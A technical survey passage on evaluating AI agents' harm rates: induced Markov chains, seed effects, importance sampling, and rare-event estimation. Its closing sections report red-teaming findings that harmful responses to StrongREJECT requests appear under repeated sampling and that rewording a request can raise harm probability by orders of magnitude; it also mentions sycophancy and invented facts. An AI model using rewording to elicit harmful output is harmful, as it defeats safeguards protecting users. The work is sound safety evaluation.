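A language model's software uses random numbers to choose among possible replies, and a seed determines those numbers. With a fixed seed, the same prompt should always get the same reply. Gross and colleagues relied on this to obtain one action per state from each language model. The later study by Gross also covers only policies with one fixed action per state. An agent in ordinary use chooses again each time it returns to a state.

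In the disk-clearing example, this matters at Checked, where policy A inspects again with probability 0.15. An agent that samples its actions then gets another chance to delete or stop. An agent with a frozen seed that inspects again once will do so every time, so its run never ends. Suppose a tester solves the chain for a large number of seeds and averages the results. The average success rate is

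0.05 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.99 = 0.743

and the share of endless loops is 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135.

| Policy A | Choosing afresh | Average over frozen seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 86.9% | 74.3% |
| Harm | 2.85% | 2.72% |
| Stops without deleting | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Never ends | 0% | 13.5% |

Trying more seeds does not help, because the error is a bias. (The figures assume that a seed's choices at Start and at Checked are independent. Software that used the same random number in both states would give yet another set of averages.)

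Testing with a single seed can be even more misleading. For 72% of seeds, the agent inspects once and then deletes, with a harm rate of 1%. For 5% it deletes immediately, with a harm rate of 40%, and for the other 23% it never deletes and does no harm. No seed gives a harm rate near 2.85%. If a tester compared policies A and B using one seed each, the two harm rates would be equal more than half the time.

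The bias disappears if no run can visit the same state twice, because a frozen agent then never reuses a choice. Game theorists have proved a similar result, that for a player who remembers everything so far, drawing a complete plan at random in advance is equivalent to drawing each move when it is due. A tester can prevent repeat visits by treating Checked at step 2 and Checked at step 3 as different states, with a new random number for each. But each seed then gives one randomly drawn policy, and averaging over seeds is Monte Carlo evaluation again.

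A frozen-seed result is correct for an agent that uses the same seed when deployed, provided the model's replies are repeatable. On shared servers, rounding differences can make replies vary even with the same seed.

### Agents that remember

Gross and colleagues put only the current state in their prompts, so their policies were memoryless by design. Most agents read the whole transcript of a run before each action. For these agents, each state of the Markov chain is a full history, and the number of histories can grow exponentially.

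With three possible actions at each step, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences of 20 actions. To build the chain, the tester needs the model's action probabilities after every shorter sequence, which requires about 1.7 billion prompts. At one second per prompt, this would take 55 years. If each action can also have two results, the number of histories rises to 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵.

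Some tasks branch much less. In the disk-clearing example, deleting and stopping both end the run, so an agent still running after k actions must have inspected k times. An agent that becomes less likely to inspect each time would need 20 states instead of two for a 20-step limit.

In other tasks, the tester has to merge histories. Merging h and h′ into one state causes no error if two conditions hold for every action a and every merged state z:

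π(a | h) = π(a | h′)

P(z | h, a) = P(z | h′, a)

Merged histories must also have the same expected reward for each action. Working backwards from the end of the run proves that histories meeting these conditions have the same value. With no steps left, they all have value zero. If merged histories have equal values with k steps left, they also have equal values with k + 1 steps left, because they have the same expected reward and lead to the same merged states with the same probabilities.

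The first condition concerns the agent and the second concerns the environment. If an agent inspects two folders, the disk ends up in the same state whichever it opens first, so the environment condition holds. The agent condition may still fail, because a language model may react differently to a warning in the latest message than to the same warning ten messages earlier. A tester can show the model both transcripts and compare its action probabilities, but this checks only the pairs of transcripts the tester tries.

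An upper bound on harm that holds for every agent requires only the condition on the environment. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reduce a transcript to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files. The agent may use the rest of the transcript to choose its action, but the rest must not affect what the action does. The calculation assumes the agent takes the most dangerous permitted action in each state, so no agent can exceed the bound, however much it remembers. In the disk-clearing example, this gives the 40% limit, far above policy A's actual harm rate.

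Baheri and Wei also calculate how much an imperfect merger can raise the upper bound on harm. Over T steps, the increase is at most Tη/2, where η is the largest difference between the next-state distributions of two merged histories, measured by adding up the absolute differences in probability. If merging misplaces one percentage point of probability at each step, η is 0.02, and the bound for a 20-step task can rise by up to 20 percentage points. To limit the increase to one point, η must be at most 0.001.

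In *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) counted how many different situations arise in 1,721 conversations from a telecom benchmark, where an agent helps customers repair their phone service. The agents sent 18,254 distinct messages and produced 2,664 distinct records of which checks they had made, and both counts were still growing at the end. The state used by the researchers' own controller consists of the kind of problem, whether it has been solved, anything that prevents a solution, and the next check on a fixed list. This state took only 69 values, and the last 179 conversations added none.

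These 69 states are enough to compute the controller's exact value because its decisions depend only on the current state. They would not necessarily give the exact value of the language models that produced the conversations, since those models received the full transcript and kept trying the checks in new combinations.

### Reasoning before acting

Many models write out their reasoning before they choose an action. Let c be one possible reasoning text. The probability of action a in state s is then a sum over all such texts:

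π(a | s) = Σ_c p(c | s) p(a | s, c)

The model's token probabilities do not give this sum directly. Right after the prompt, they give the probability of each possible first token of the reasoning. Once the model has written a complete reasoning text c, they give p(a | s, c) for that text only. A reasoning text may have thousands of tokens, so there are far too many possible texts to list.

The tester can instead sample some reasoning texts and average the action probabilities that follow them. This estimate is unbiased but has sampling error. It is more precise than counting which action the model takes after each text. Suppose half of the texts lead to a deletion with probability 0.98 and the other half with probability 0.62, for an overall probability of 0.80. Counting actions has a variance of 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 per text, while averaging probabilities has a variance of 0.18² = 0.032, so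 averaging needs about a fifth as many texts for the same precision. The gain is small if the reasoning nearly always determines the action.

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured how far the reasoning determines the final answer in two open reasoning models. They sampled 50 reasoning texts for each of ten prompts per task, then calculated bounds on the probabilities of the model's possible answers after each text. In a programming task, among the texts in which the model had drafted secure code, 22% in one model and 49% in the other still left more than a 10% chance that the final answer would contain insecure code. Among the texts in which the models had decided to refuse a request for toxic content, the corresponding figures were 5.8% and 3.0%. A tester therefore cannot safely infer the final answer from the reasoning, at least for code.

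### Sampling actions state by state

Even without the action probabilities, a tester who knows the environment's transitions can do better than plain rollouts. The tester puts the model in each state many times, uses the observed action frequencies in place of π(a | s), and solves the resulting chain. The answer is no longer exact, but its only sampling error comes from the agent's choices.

If the tester takes 200 samples at Start and 200 at Checked, the standard error of policy A's harm rate is about 0.6 percentage points. A rollout takes 2.06 model calls on average, so the same 400 calls would produce about 194 rollouts, which give a standard error of 1.2 points. Monte Carlo evaluation would need about four times as many calls to match the standard error of the state-by-state method.

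The reason is that a rollout contains two kinds of chance. At each state s, the agent's choice affects the expected return, with a variance of σ²_act(s). The environment's response to that choice then adds a variance of σ²_env(s). If N(s) is the average number of visits to s per run, the total variance of one rollout's return is

Var(R) = Σ_s N(s) [σ²_act(s) + σ²_env(s)]

For policy A's harm rate, the parts are as follows.

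| Source of chance | Variance |
|---|---|
| Agent's choice at Start | 0.00727 |
| Agent's choice at Checked | 0.000005 |
| Result of a deletion at Start | 0.01200 |
| Result of a deletion at Checked | 0.00839 |
| Total | 0.02766 |

The total variance is 0.0285 × 0.9715, the usual variance of a yes-or-no result. Almost three-quarters of it comes from the environment, whose probabilities the tester knows, so solving the chain removes that part.

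The agent's part remains. An error in the action frequencies at s affects the value once for every visit to s. With m(s) samples at each state, the variance of the estimate is therefore approximately

Σ_s N(s)² σ²_act(s) / m(s)

At Start, N is 1, so the variance is 0.00727/200 and the standard error is 0.60 points. Checked adds almost nothing to this. If the tester samples each state as often as n rollouts would visit it, m(s) is nN(s), and the formula gives exactly the variance of the average of n rollouts, minus the environment's contribution.

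The tester can also choose how to divide the samples among states. The best division is proportional to N(s)σ_act(s), here about 390 samples at Start and 10 at Checked, and it lowers the standard error to 0.44 points. In practice, the tester would first need a small trial to find out which states matter most.

Choosing where to sample helps most with rare harms. Suppose an agent does harm only if it takes three particular actions in a row, each with a 1% chance. The harm rate is one in a million, and estimating it with a standard error one tenth its size would take 100 million rollouts. Sampling each of the three states separately gives the same relative precision with 30,000 samples per state, or 90,000 in all. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (2024) analyses a related method that solves a Bellman equation from short pieces of runs, whereas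 the Monte Carlo estimator must follow each run to its end. Both methods need each state to contain everything relevant to what follows. State-by-state sampling also requires an environment that can start from an intermediate state.

The method's advantage over rollouts can vanish. If the environment always responds to the same action in the same way, it adds no randomness for the calculation to remove. An agent editing files in a sandbox often works in nearly such an environment. Choosing where to sample is then the only way to reduce the error, and it doesn't help if every state contributes equally to that error. The method also fails if the agent's memory makes every history a separate state, because the tester cannot take 200 samples in each of billions of states. If the tester doesn't know the transition probabilities and estimates them from the same runs, the environment's part of the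 error returns.

### Estimating the transitions from logs

Suppose the tester does not know how the disk-clearing environment behaves, but has logs of 100 complete runs. In 90 of them the agent moved from Start to Checked, and in 2 it did harm directly from Start. The logs contain 106 visits to Checked, of which 16 led to another inspection and 1 led to harm. The fitted chain has a harm rate of

2/100 + (90/100) × (1/106) / (1 − 16/106) = 3/100

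This is the share of the 100 runs in which the agent did harm. Solving any chain fitted by plain counting to complete runs likewise gives the average score in the logs, with all of that average's sampling error.

Fitting a chain can still help with a narrower question, such as the success rate on one task that has few runs of its own. If runs of other tasks pass through the same later states, they provide information about what happens from there. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (2023) shows that, with enough data, the size of the gain depends on this sharing, which it calls trajectory pooling. Specifically, the gain depends on what fraction of the runs reaching a later state passed through the state of interest first. In the disk-clearing example, every run begins at Start, so that fraction is 1 and there is no gain.

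The tester can also allow for errors in the estimated transitions. Baheri and Wei surround each estimated distribution with a range of plausible ones and solve for the worst case within the range. With n observations of an action that has k possible results, the range includes every distribution that differs from the estimate by at most

β = √[(2/n) ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ)]

in the sum of absolute differences. R is the number of combinations of state and action, and δ is the accepted probability that any of the ranges misses the truth. To keep the formula valid for logs, Baheri and Wei fix n before looking at the data and discard any further observations.

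Suppose 10 of 1,000 logged deletions at Checked did harm. With two results, two kinds of deletion and δ = 0.05, β is 0.094. Half of β can move from success to harm, so the upper bound on a deletion's harm rate is 5.7%, compared with the observed 1%. With 100,000 deletions and the same observed rate, the bound would be 1.5%. For the original 1,000 deletions, an exact binomial calculation gives a bound of about 1.8%, so the general formula is quite conservative when there are only two results. Either bound can be used in the chain because, as Volk and colleagues note, Storm also solves models whose transition probabilities are ranges.

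The alternative is to treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. In a test by Baheri and Wei with a simulated file system, the logs contained no example of one hazard, and a calculation from the raw frequencies wrongly certified the system as safe.

### Markov chains fitted to agents' traces

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a method for building a chain from records of agents at work. It groups the recorded steps into states such as planning, calling a tool and retrying, then counts the transitions between states and the exits to success or failure. Solving the chain gives the probability of success within any given number of steps, so a developer could use it to predict the success rate under a larger step limit.

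That prediction can be badly wrong if the states omit something important, such as task difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks are impossible, and on the other half the agent has a 30% chance of success at each step. With a limit of 10 steps, the agent solves 48.6% of tasks. A chain with a single unfinished state, fitted to these runs, has a success probability of about 7.3% per step and predicts that the agent would solve 98% of tasks within 50 steps. The true figure is 50%, because the extra steps go almost entirely to impossible tasks.

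TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes two tests for poor fit. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the number of steps that successful runs took with the distribution the chain predicts. Given enough runs, it would reject the chain in the example, because successful runs take about 3 steps on average and the chain predicts about 14. The Akaike information criterion compares the chain with one in which the next state depends on the last two states. It rewards a better fit and penalises extra parameters.

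The two tests detect different faults. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* applied them to 15 sets of simulated runs in which each state depended on the two before it. The test of success times rejected none of the fitted chains, but the Akaike criterion rejected all of them. On 30 sets generated by an ordinary Markov chain, the combined procedure correctly accepted every fit.

The main validation used seven further sets of 400 simulated runs, half for fitting and half for testing. The predicted probability of success within a given number of steps differed from the observed share by at most 5.3 percentage points. Chance alone can easily produce a 5-point difference between the success rates of two groups of 200 runs. But Markov chains generated all these runs, so the result shows only that the method can recover a chain where one exists. The paper leaves tests on the raw records of SWE-bench and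 tau-bench to future work, so it is still unclear whether real agents' records would pass.

The paper's formula for repeated attempts, pass^k = Rᵏ, where R is the chain's success rate, has a related problem because it ignores differences in difficulty between tasks. For the SWE-bench agent that scored 34.4%, it would give a pass^5 of 0.5%, while the measured value is 15.5%. The paper acknowledges that such differences make the formula inaccurate, and recommends using the gap between the predicted and measured values to detect them.

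The method would also need a change before it could be used for rare harms, because it adds one to every count to avoid probabilities of zero. In a chain with five unfinished states and two endings, a state that the agent visited 100 times without a failure gets a failure probability of 1/107. Ten such steps give a 9% chance of failure, even if the logs contain no failures.

### Bellman Language Models

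Vatsa and Eiers use estimated transitions to choose an agent's actions rather than to evaluate them. They use simple rules to turn each conversation into a state, and they estimate each action's cost and each result's probability from the logs. A standard algorithm then finds the policy with the lowest expected cost. A controller carries out this policy and calls the language model only when the state does not determine what to send. Vatsa and Eiers call the combination a Bellman language model.

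The solved policy is optimal for the estimates but may not be optimal for the task. Merging conversations into states can also lose information. If the conversations in each state differ by at most ε in the expected cost of any action, merging them raises the expected cost by at most 2ε per decision. The rules can also record a conversation incorrectly. In the telecom training data, 90% of the checks they recorded had taken place, and they missed 12.5% of the checks that took place.

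Optimisation makes some of these errors worse. An algorithm that searches for the lowest estimated cost tends to choose actions whose costs have been underestimated, so the cost it calculates is likely to be too low. Vatsa and Eiers therefore measured success by running the controller on new tasks. On one set of 114 telecom tasks, the open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 31 on its own and 102 with the controller.

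That large gain came mainly from the controller making every relevant check, whereas the model often passed the customer to a human too early. It did not come from finding the best order of checks. The controller solved 103 tasks with the order in the benchmark's troubleshooting guide and 97 with a random order, and chance could easily explain the differences between orders.

The accuracy of the estimates mattered more in another experiment, on failed software tests at Mozilla. The controller had to decide whether a failure came from a real fault in new code or from an unreliable test. Withdrawing the new code was the cheapest action only if the probability of a real fault was above 75%. When the controller was most confident, it was right 72% of the time, so it withdrew code too often. The solver worked properly with both the original and the corrected probabilities, but the correction lowered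 the average cost per failure from $16.18 to $14.16.

### When the model's text is the chain

If each state is the text written so far, the language model supplies all the transition probabilities. Spieker and colleagues built chains of this kind for a manufacturing planner. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) had earlier built them for several general-purpose open models and checked them with Storm in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*.

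To keep the number of texts manageable, they followed only the most likely tokens at each step, up to a chosen total probability or number of tokens, and sent the rest to a state that ends the run. Even so, five tokens of text from Mistral-7B required about 255,000 states and more than 13 hours of computing. The model was completing "The player won because", and the computed probability that the text leaned towards male terms was 3.65%.

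The 3.65% figure is exact only for the truncated process. At each step, the researchers kept at most 15 tokens and stopped adding tokens once those kept held 80% of the probability. If they kept exactly 80% each time, only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the probability would remain after five tokens. The calculation counts none of the discarded texts as male-leaning, so 3.65% is a lower bound, and the true probability could be much higher.

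Wadhwa and colleagues' method, BEAVER, also gives an upper bound by tracking the unresolved probability. It always extends the most likely unfinished text, which resolves every text above a given probability in the fewest possible model calls. The bounds are valid no matter when the tester stops.

BEAVER's bounds can also be wide. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on prompts designed to produce toxic text, with responses of at most 32 tokens, the average lower and upper bounds on the probability of a non-toxic response were 56.6% and 78.6% after about 580 model calls per prompt. Ordinary sampling with the same number of calls would give 18 full-length responses and a 95% interval of about ±22 points. That interval is twice as wide as BEAVER's and might not contain the true probability. But with about 2,500 calls, sampling would give an interval as narrow as BEAVER's.

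Wadhwa and colleagues report that BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as sampling did. Their sampling method also had to give bounds that were certain to hold, so it added up the probabilities of the distinct responses it had sampled. Ordinary Monte Carlo evaluation, whose bounds have a small chance of being wrong, would have done much better. BEAVER's bounds are certain only for individual prompts. To draw conclusions about a wider population of prompts, the researchers sampled 300 of them and calculated an ordinary confidence interval.

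For an agent that answers with short commands, such bounds could replace exact action probabilities in the induced chain, but the unresolved probability would have to be very small. In the disk-clearing example, if 2% of the probability at Start were unresolved and could belong to any action, the harm rate would be uncertain by up to 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8 percentage points, which is as large as the difference between policies A and B.

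## Importance sampling from another policy's rollouts

Importance sampling reweights one policy's rollouts to evaluate another. A tester can therefore evaluate a new agent from an old agent's logs, without running the new agent and risking damage. Unlike solving for a policy's value, the method does not require the environment's transition probabilities or a manageable number of states. It also works for agents that remember their whole history. However, the tester must know how likely both policies were to choose each logged action, and the error can grow exponentially with the length of a run.

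### Why the environment cancels out

Write π_b for the behaviour policy, which produced the rollouts, and π_e for the target policy, the one to be evaluated. The probability of a rollout τ under the behaviour policy is

p_b(τ) = P(s₁) × Πₜ π_b(aₜ | hₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where Π stands for a product over all steps. The target policy's value is the sum of p_e(τ)R(τ) over all rollouts. Multiplying and dividing each term by p_b(τ) gives

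J(π_e) = Σ_τ p_b(τ) × [p_e(τ)/p_b(τ)] × R(τ)

which is an average over the behaviour policy's rollouts. The fraction in brackets is the importance ratio, or weight, w(τ). Both policies act in the same environment, so the starting and transition probabilities appear above and below the line and cancel:

w(τ) = Πₜ π_e(aₜ | hₜ) / π_b(aₜ | hₜ)

The tester multiplies each logged score by its weight and takes the average:

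Ĵ(π_e) = (1/n) Σᵢ w(τᵢ) R(τᵢ)

This estimate is unbiased if the behaviour policy can produce every rollout that contributes to the target policy's value.

The cancellation fails if the environment has changed. For example, the tester cannot use logs from containers with little memory to estimate how an agent would do with more memory. The prompt and temperature are part of the policy, so the tester can account for changes to them by recalculating the action probabilities.

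### Policy B's harm rate from policy A's rollouts

The two disk-clearing policies differ only at Start, so the ratios at all other states are 1. Each run visits Start once, so a rollout of policy A has a weight of 0.92/0.90 = 1.022 if it began with an inspection, 0.03/0.05 = 0.6 if it began with a deletion, and 1 if the agent stopped immediately.

| Policy A's rollout | Probability | Weight | Contribution to B's harm rate |
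|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a deletion at Start | 2.00% | 0.600 | 1.20% |
| Harm from a deletion at Checked | 0.85% | 1.022 | 0.87% |
| No harm | 97.15% | 0.6, 1 or 1.022 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 2.07% |

The weighted average is policy B's true harm rate. Its variance per rollout is

0.0200 × 0.6² + 0.00847 × 1.022² − 0.0207² = 0.0156

Policy B's own rollouts have a variance of 0.0202, so policy A's rollouts estimate policy B's harm rate with 23% less variance than policy B's own. The variance is lower because policy A more often deletes without looking, so its logs contain more examples of the main cause of harm, and each example gets less weight. Policy B's rollouts, however, estimate policy A's harm rate with 48% more variance than policy A's own.

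The saving is much larger for the difference between the two harm rates. If h is 1 for a harmful rollout and 0 otherwise, each of policy A's rollouts contributes (1 − w)h to the estimated difference. That is 0.4 for harm from an unchecked deletion, −0.022 for harm after an inspection, and 0 for every harmless run. The variance is 0.0031, compared with 0.0479 for separate rollouts of the two policies. At 5% significance and 80% power, the tester needs about 400 rollouts of policy A and none of policy B, instead of 6,160 of each. (With 400 rollouts, only about eight would contain a harmful unchecked deletion, so the normal approximation behind this figure is rough.)

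Most of the gain comes from using the same rollouts for both policies. The two policies behave identically after an inspection, so random variation from that point on affects both estimates almost equally and nearly cancels in their difference.

### Overlap and effective sample size

The behaviour policy must sometimes take every action that matters to the target policy's score, a condition statisticians call overlap. Suppose the logs come from a cautious agent that, at Start, inspects 95% of the time, stops 5% of the time and never deletes. Reweighting its rollouts for policy A gives a harm rate of 0.90 × 0.0094 = 0.85%, instead of the correct 2.85%. More logs from this agent would not help, because none would contain an unchecked deletion. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about auditing agents from operational logs.

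Overlap can also be too weak to be useful. If the cautious agent deletes at Start once in 10,000 runs, the estimate becomes unbiased, but each unchecked deletion has a weight of 0.05/0.0001 = 500. A set of 1,000 rollouts has a 90% chance of containing no such deletion, so the tester would usually get an answer close to 0.85%, and occasionally a much larger one.

The usual measure of this problem is the effective sample size. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models with old samples, gives the standard formula:

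ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is n if all n weights are equal, and close to 1 if one weight is far larger than the rest. For large samples, it is about n divided by the average squared weight. With policy A as the behaviour policy and policy B as the target, the average squared weight is 1.008, so 100 rollouts have an effective sample size of 99.

The formula ignores the score, so it gives 99 here even though policy A's 100 rollouts are as informative about policy B's harm rate as about 130 of policy B's own. It also uses only the weights in the sample, so it can give too high a value when the sample misses rare, large weights. For the agent that deletes once in 10,000 runs, the true average squared weight is about 26, so 1,000 rollouts have an effective sample size of about 39. But in the 90% of samples without a deletion at Start, all the weights are close to 1, and the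 formula gives almost 1,000.

Averaging the weights is another simple check, because their true average is always 1. In those samples the average would be about 0.95, which shows that 5% of the target policy's behaviour is missing. The check is less useful on long tasks, where the average weight is very noisy.

A tester who can collect new data can prevent large weights by running the target policy in half of the rollouts and the other policy in the rest, then using the average of the two policies' rollout probabilities as the denominator of the ratio. No weight can then exceed 2. However, this gives up the advantage of not having to run the target policy.

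### How the error grows with the length of a run

In the disk-clearing example, the two policies differ in one decision. Most agents make many decisions, and the weight is the product of the ratios for all of them. If each step multiplies the average squared weight by 1.2, thirty steps multiply it by 1.2³⁰ ≈ 237, so 10,000 logged rollouts have an effective sample size of about 42.

Even fairly similar policies can produce a factor of 1.2. For example, the behaviour policy might choose between two actions with equal probability while the target policy chooses one of them about 72% of the time. After 30 such choices, the average weight is still 1, but the median weight is 0.035 and the largest possible weight is about 65,000. Most samples contain too few of the large weights, so most estimates are too low, and an occasional one is far too high.

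The variance of the importance weights can be much larger than its sample estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calculates this variance in an example where it grows by a factor of about 1.4 per step, reaching 2.8 after 4 steps, 256 after 16 and 5.8 billion after 64. But the variance estimated from 100,000 simulated runs was lower after 64 steps than after 32, even though the true variance grows with every step. The runs that account for most of the true variance were too rare to appear in the sample.

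Several variants of the estimator reduce the problem. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, set out the main ones. The per-decision estimator multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, since later choices cannot affect it:

Ĵ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ w₁:ₜ rₜ

If an agent leaks a password at step 5 of 30, the factor is 1.2⁵ = 2.5 instead of 1.2³⁰ = 237. When the only reward comes at the end of the run, as in most agent benchmarks, this estimator is the same as the ordinary one.

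The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rollouts:

Ĵ = Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The self-normalized estimator has a small bias that disappears in large samples. Its estimate always lies between the lowest and highest observed scores, whereas the ordinary estimator can return a success rate above 100%. But if one rollout's weight is much larger than all the others combined, the estimate is close to that rollout's score.

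The marginalised estimator avoids the product by weighting each reward by the ratio of how often the two policies reach the same state and take the same action. This can help greatly when many histories lead to one state. It does not help when the state is the agent's full history, because only one sequence of actions and observations leads to each history, so the ratio becomes the original product again.

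### Two versions of a model, or two models

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) concludes that the growth in variance restricts ordinary importance sampling to target policies very close to the behaviour policy. Two versions of one model can be that close. If the disk-clearing policies faced a choice like the one at Start thirty times, the average squared weight would be only 1.008³⁰ ≈ 1.3. A small change to a prompt, or brief further training, might have a similarly small effect on an agent's choices.

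Two models from different developers usually differ in thousands of small choices of wording. If the target model assigns each logged token a probability 5% lower, on average, than the model that wrote it, the typical importance weight for a 2,000-token run is 0.95²⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁵. Even if the two agents issued the same commands and succeeded equally often, the logs of one would be useless for estimating the other's score this way.

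Two policies that are versions of one model may not overlap enough either. Liu and colleagues measured the ratios on four agent benchmarks. In two of them, the target policy had been fine-tuned from the behaviour policy, and in the other two, the behaviour policy was a general-purpose Llama model. The weights of individual runs spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, depending on the benchmark. Part of this spread arose because the tests had the target policy choose half of its actions at random.

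Liu and colleagues then checked whether importance sampling could rank policies that took between 0% and 100% of their actions at random. A rank correlation of 1 means the correct order and −1 the reverse. Ordinary importance sampling averaged −0.61 over six comparisons. The self-normalised version averaged 0.48, but its correlation was zero on both ALFWorld comparisons, where a single run carried nearly all the weight. The researchers attribute its better results on the other comparisons to ties between numbers too small for the computer to represent.

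This was a severe test of importance sampling because the agents that produced the logs always chose the most probable token. The behaviour policy was therefore deterministic, and the overlap condition failed. The test used the model's token probabilities as a substitute. The results are a good reason not to apply importance sampling to logs recorded at temperature zero, but they do not show how it would perform on logs from an agent that samples its actions.

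### Which text the ratio should cover

Many of the differences between two models' outputs have no effect on the environment. If an agent writes a reasoning text c before action a, the tester can use the ratio for the whole output, p_e(c, a)/p_b(c, a), or the ratio for the action alone, π_e(a)/π_b(a). The second is the average of the first over all the reasoning texts with which the behaviour policy reaches that action:

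Σ_c p_b(c | a) × p_e(c, a)/p_b(c, a) = π_e(a)/π_b(a)

Both ratios therefore give unbiased estimates, and the variance of the action ratio's estimate is never higher than that of the other. *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (2026) recommends the action ratio for programs written by language models, so that unusual reasoning does not give an ordinary program an extreme weight.

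As when solving the induced chain, the tester has to estimate the action's probability from a sample of reasoning texts, which adds some error. If the agent rereads its reasoning at later steps, the text is part of the history, so the tester can't simply leave it out.

Even without reasoning, different texts can have the same effect. In one run that Liu and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated household wrote "go to garbagecan 1." when it was already at the bin. The program that passed on its commands found no valid match and substituted "go to cabinet 1". The correct ratio for that step would use the total probability of all the texts that the program converts to "go to cabinet 1". Nobody can list all of those texts, so the researchers scored only the standard wording of the executed command, which made their ratios approximate.

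### When the probabilities are hidden

Importance sampling requires the probability of each logged action under both policies. Some providers do not release token probabilities, and some withdraw old models, which makes it impossible to recalculate the probabilities later. Developers who want to reuse their logs should therefore record the probabilities when the agent runs.

If the agent chooses from a short list of actions, the tester can estimate the behaviour policy from how often each action appears in the logs. Zhou and colleagues explain why this can work better than using the true probabilities. If policy A happens to delete at Start in 7% of the logged runs instead of 5%, using the observed frequency instead of the true probability corrects for the chance difference. In the disk-clearing example, using observed frequencies lowers the variance of the estimate of policy B's harm rate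 by a further 16% in large samples.

Estimating the behaviour policy introduces a bias in small samples. With 20 rollouts of policy A, there is a 36% chance that none begins with a deletion, in which case the estimate leaves out the harm from unchecked deletions. As a result, the estimate averages 1.64% instead of 2.07%. With 100 rollouts, the bias is below 0.01 percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues prove that estimating the behaviour policy from longer histories further lowers the large-sample variance of the ordinary and per-decision estimators, but increases their bias in small samples. For the marginalised estimator, longer histories raise the variance as well. The proofs assume that every action has at least some minimum probability. An agent that writes free text does not satisfy this in any useful way, since most of its messages appear only once in the logs and we can learn almost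 nothing about their probabilities from their frequencies. Doubly robust estimators can compensate for some errors in the ratios by using a model that predicts scores.

### Harmful responses that appear once in thousands of samples

So far the behaviour policy has been whatever produced the logs, but a tester can also choose one that makes a rare event more common. The ideal choice would produce only rollouts that contain the event, in the same relative proportions as under the target policy. Every weight would then equal the event's probability, and the estimate would have no variance. Nobody can construct this policy without already knowing that probability, but an approximation can still greatly reduce the number of samples needed.

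Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the variance into two parts. If μ is the event's probability under the target policy and r its probability under the behaviour policy, the variance of an estimate from n samples is

(μ²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

The first term in brackets falls as the event becomes more common. The second, D, measures how far the behaviour policy distorts the proportions of the different ways the event can happen, and is zero if it doesn't distort them. For policy B's harm rate estimated from policy A's rollouts, the two terms are 34.1 and 2.5. With policy B's own rollouts, they would be 47.4 and 0.

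Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied the method to harmful responses from language models. They used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any tricks to get round a model's safeguards. Five open models answered, and another model judged whether each response was harmful. The researchers collected one response to each request with the model always choosing its most probable token, and then 10,000 at temperature 1.

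| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one attempt | At least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling also changed the models' safety ranking. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request. A ranking based on one response per request may therefore not hold for a service that answers similar requests millions of times.

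The right-hand column is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly marked one harmless response in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would have at least one such mark even if the model never misbehaved. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge errs much less often, at most about twice in 100,000 of Olmo's responses. Judge errors are therefore unlikely to explain the high figures for the Llama and Qwen models, unless the judge is much less accurate on their responses.

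#### Estimating the probabilities from fewer samples

Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful response to each request. They sampled from a version of each model that was more likely to give harmful output, and weighted the samples to correct for the difference. They chose this version using 10% of the requests, drew 1,000 samples from it for each request, and compared the estimates with the frequencies in the 10,000 ordinary samples.

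The estimates generally agreed with these reference values and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. According to the paper, 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. At that rate, 500 responses drawn by ordinary sampling would include no harmful responses 95% of the time.

The reference values are themselves imprecise at this level. At a probability of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 responses contain one harmful response on average, and a single observed case is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 3 in a million to 6 in 10,000. The comparison also left out requests with no harmful response among the 10,000. At a true probability of 10⁻⁴, this would remove 37% of requests and leave reference values that are, on average, more than 50% too high. The agreement is therefore convincing for probabilities of 10⁻³ and above, but less so near 10⁻⁴.

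Importance sampling also worked for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and invented facts. In tests of two models on 20 questions for each behavior, it was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behavior.

#### Rewording the request

With a more efficient way to measure each probability, Angell and colleagues could test how much the wording of a request affects the chance of a harmful response. Another model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning the same. The estimated probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 10 million with the original wording and 28% with the most harmful rewording. The first estimate is far too low for the reference samples to confirm, but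 the second is easy to check. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful responses sooner.

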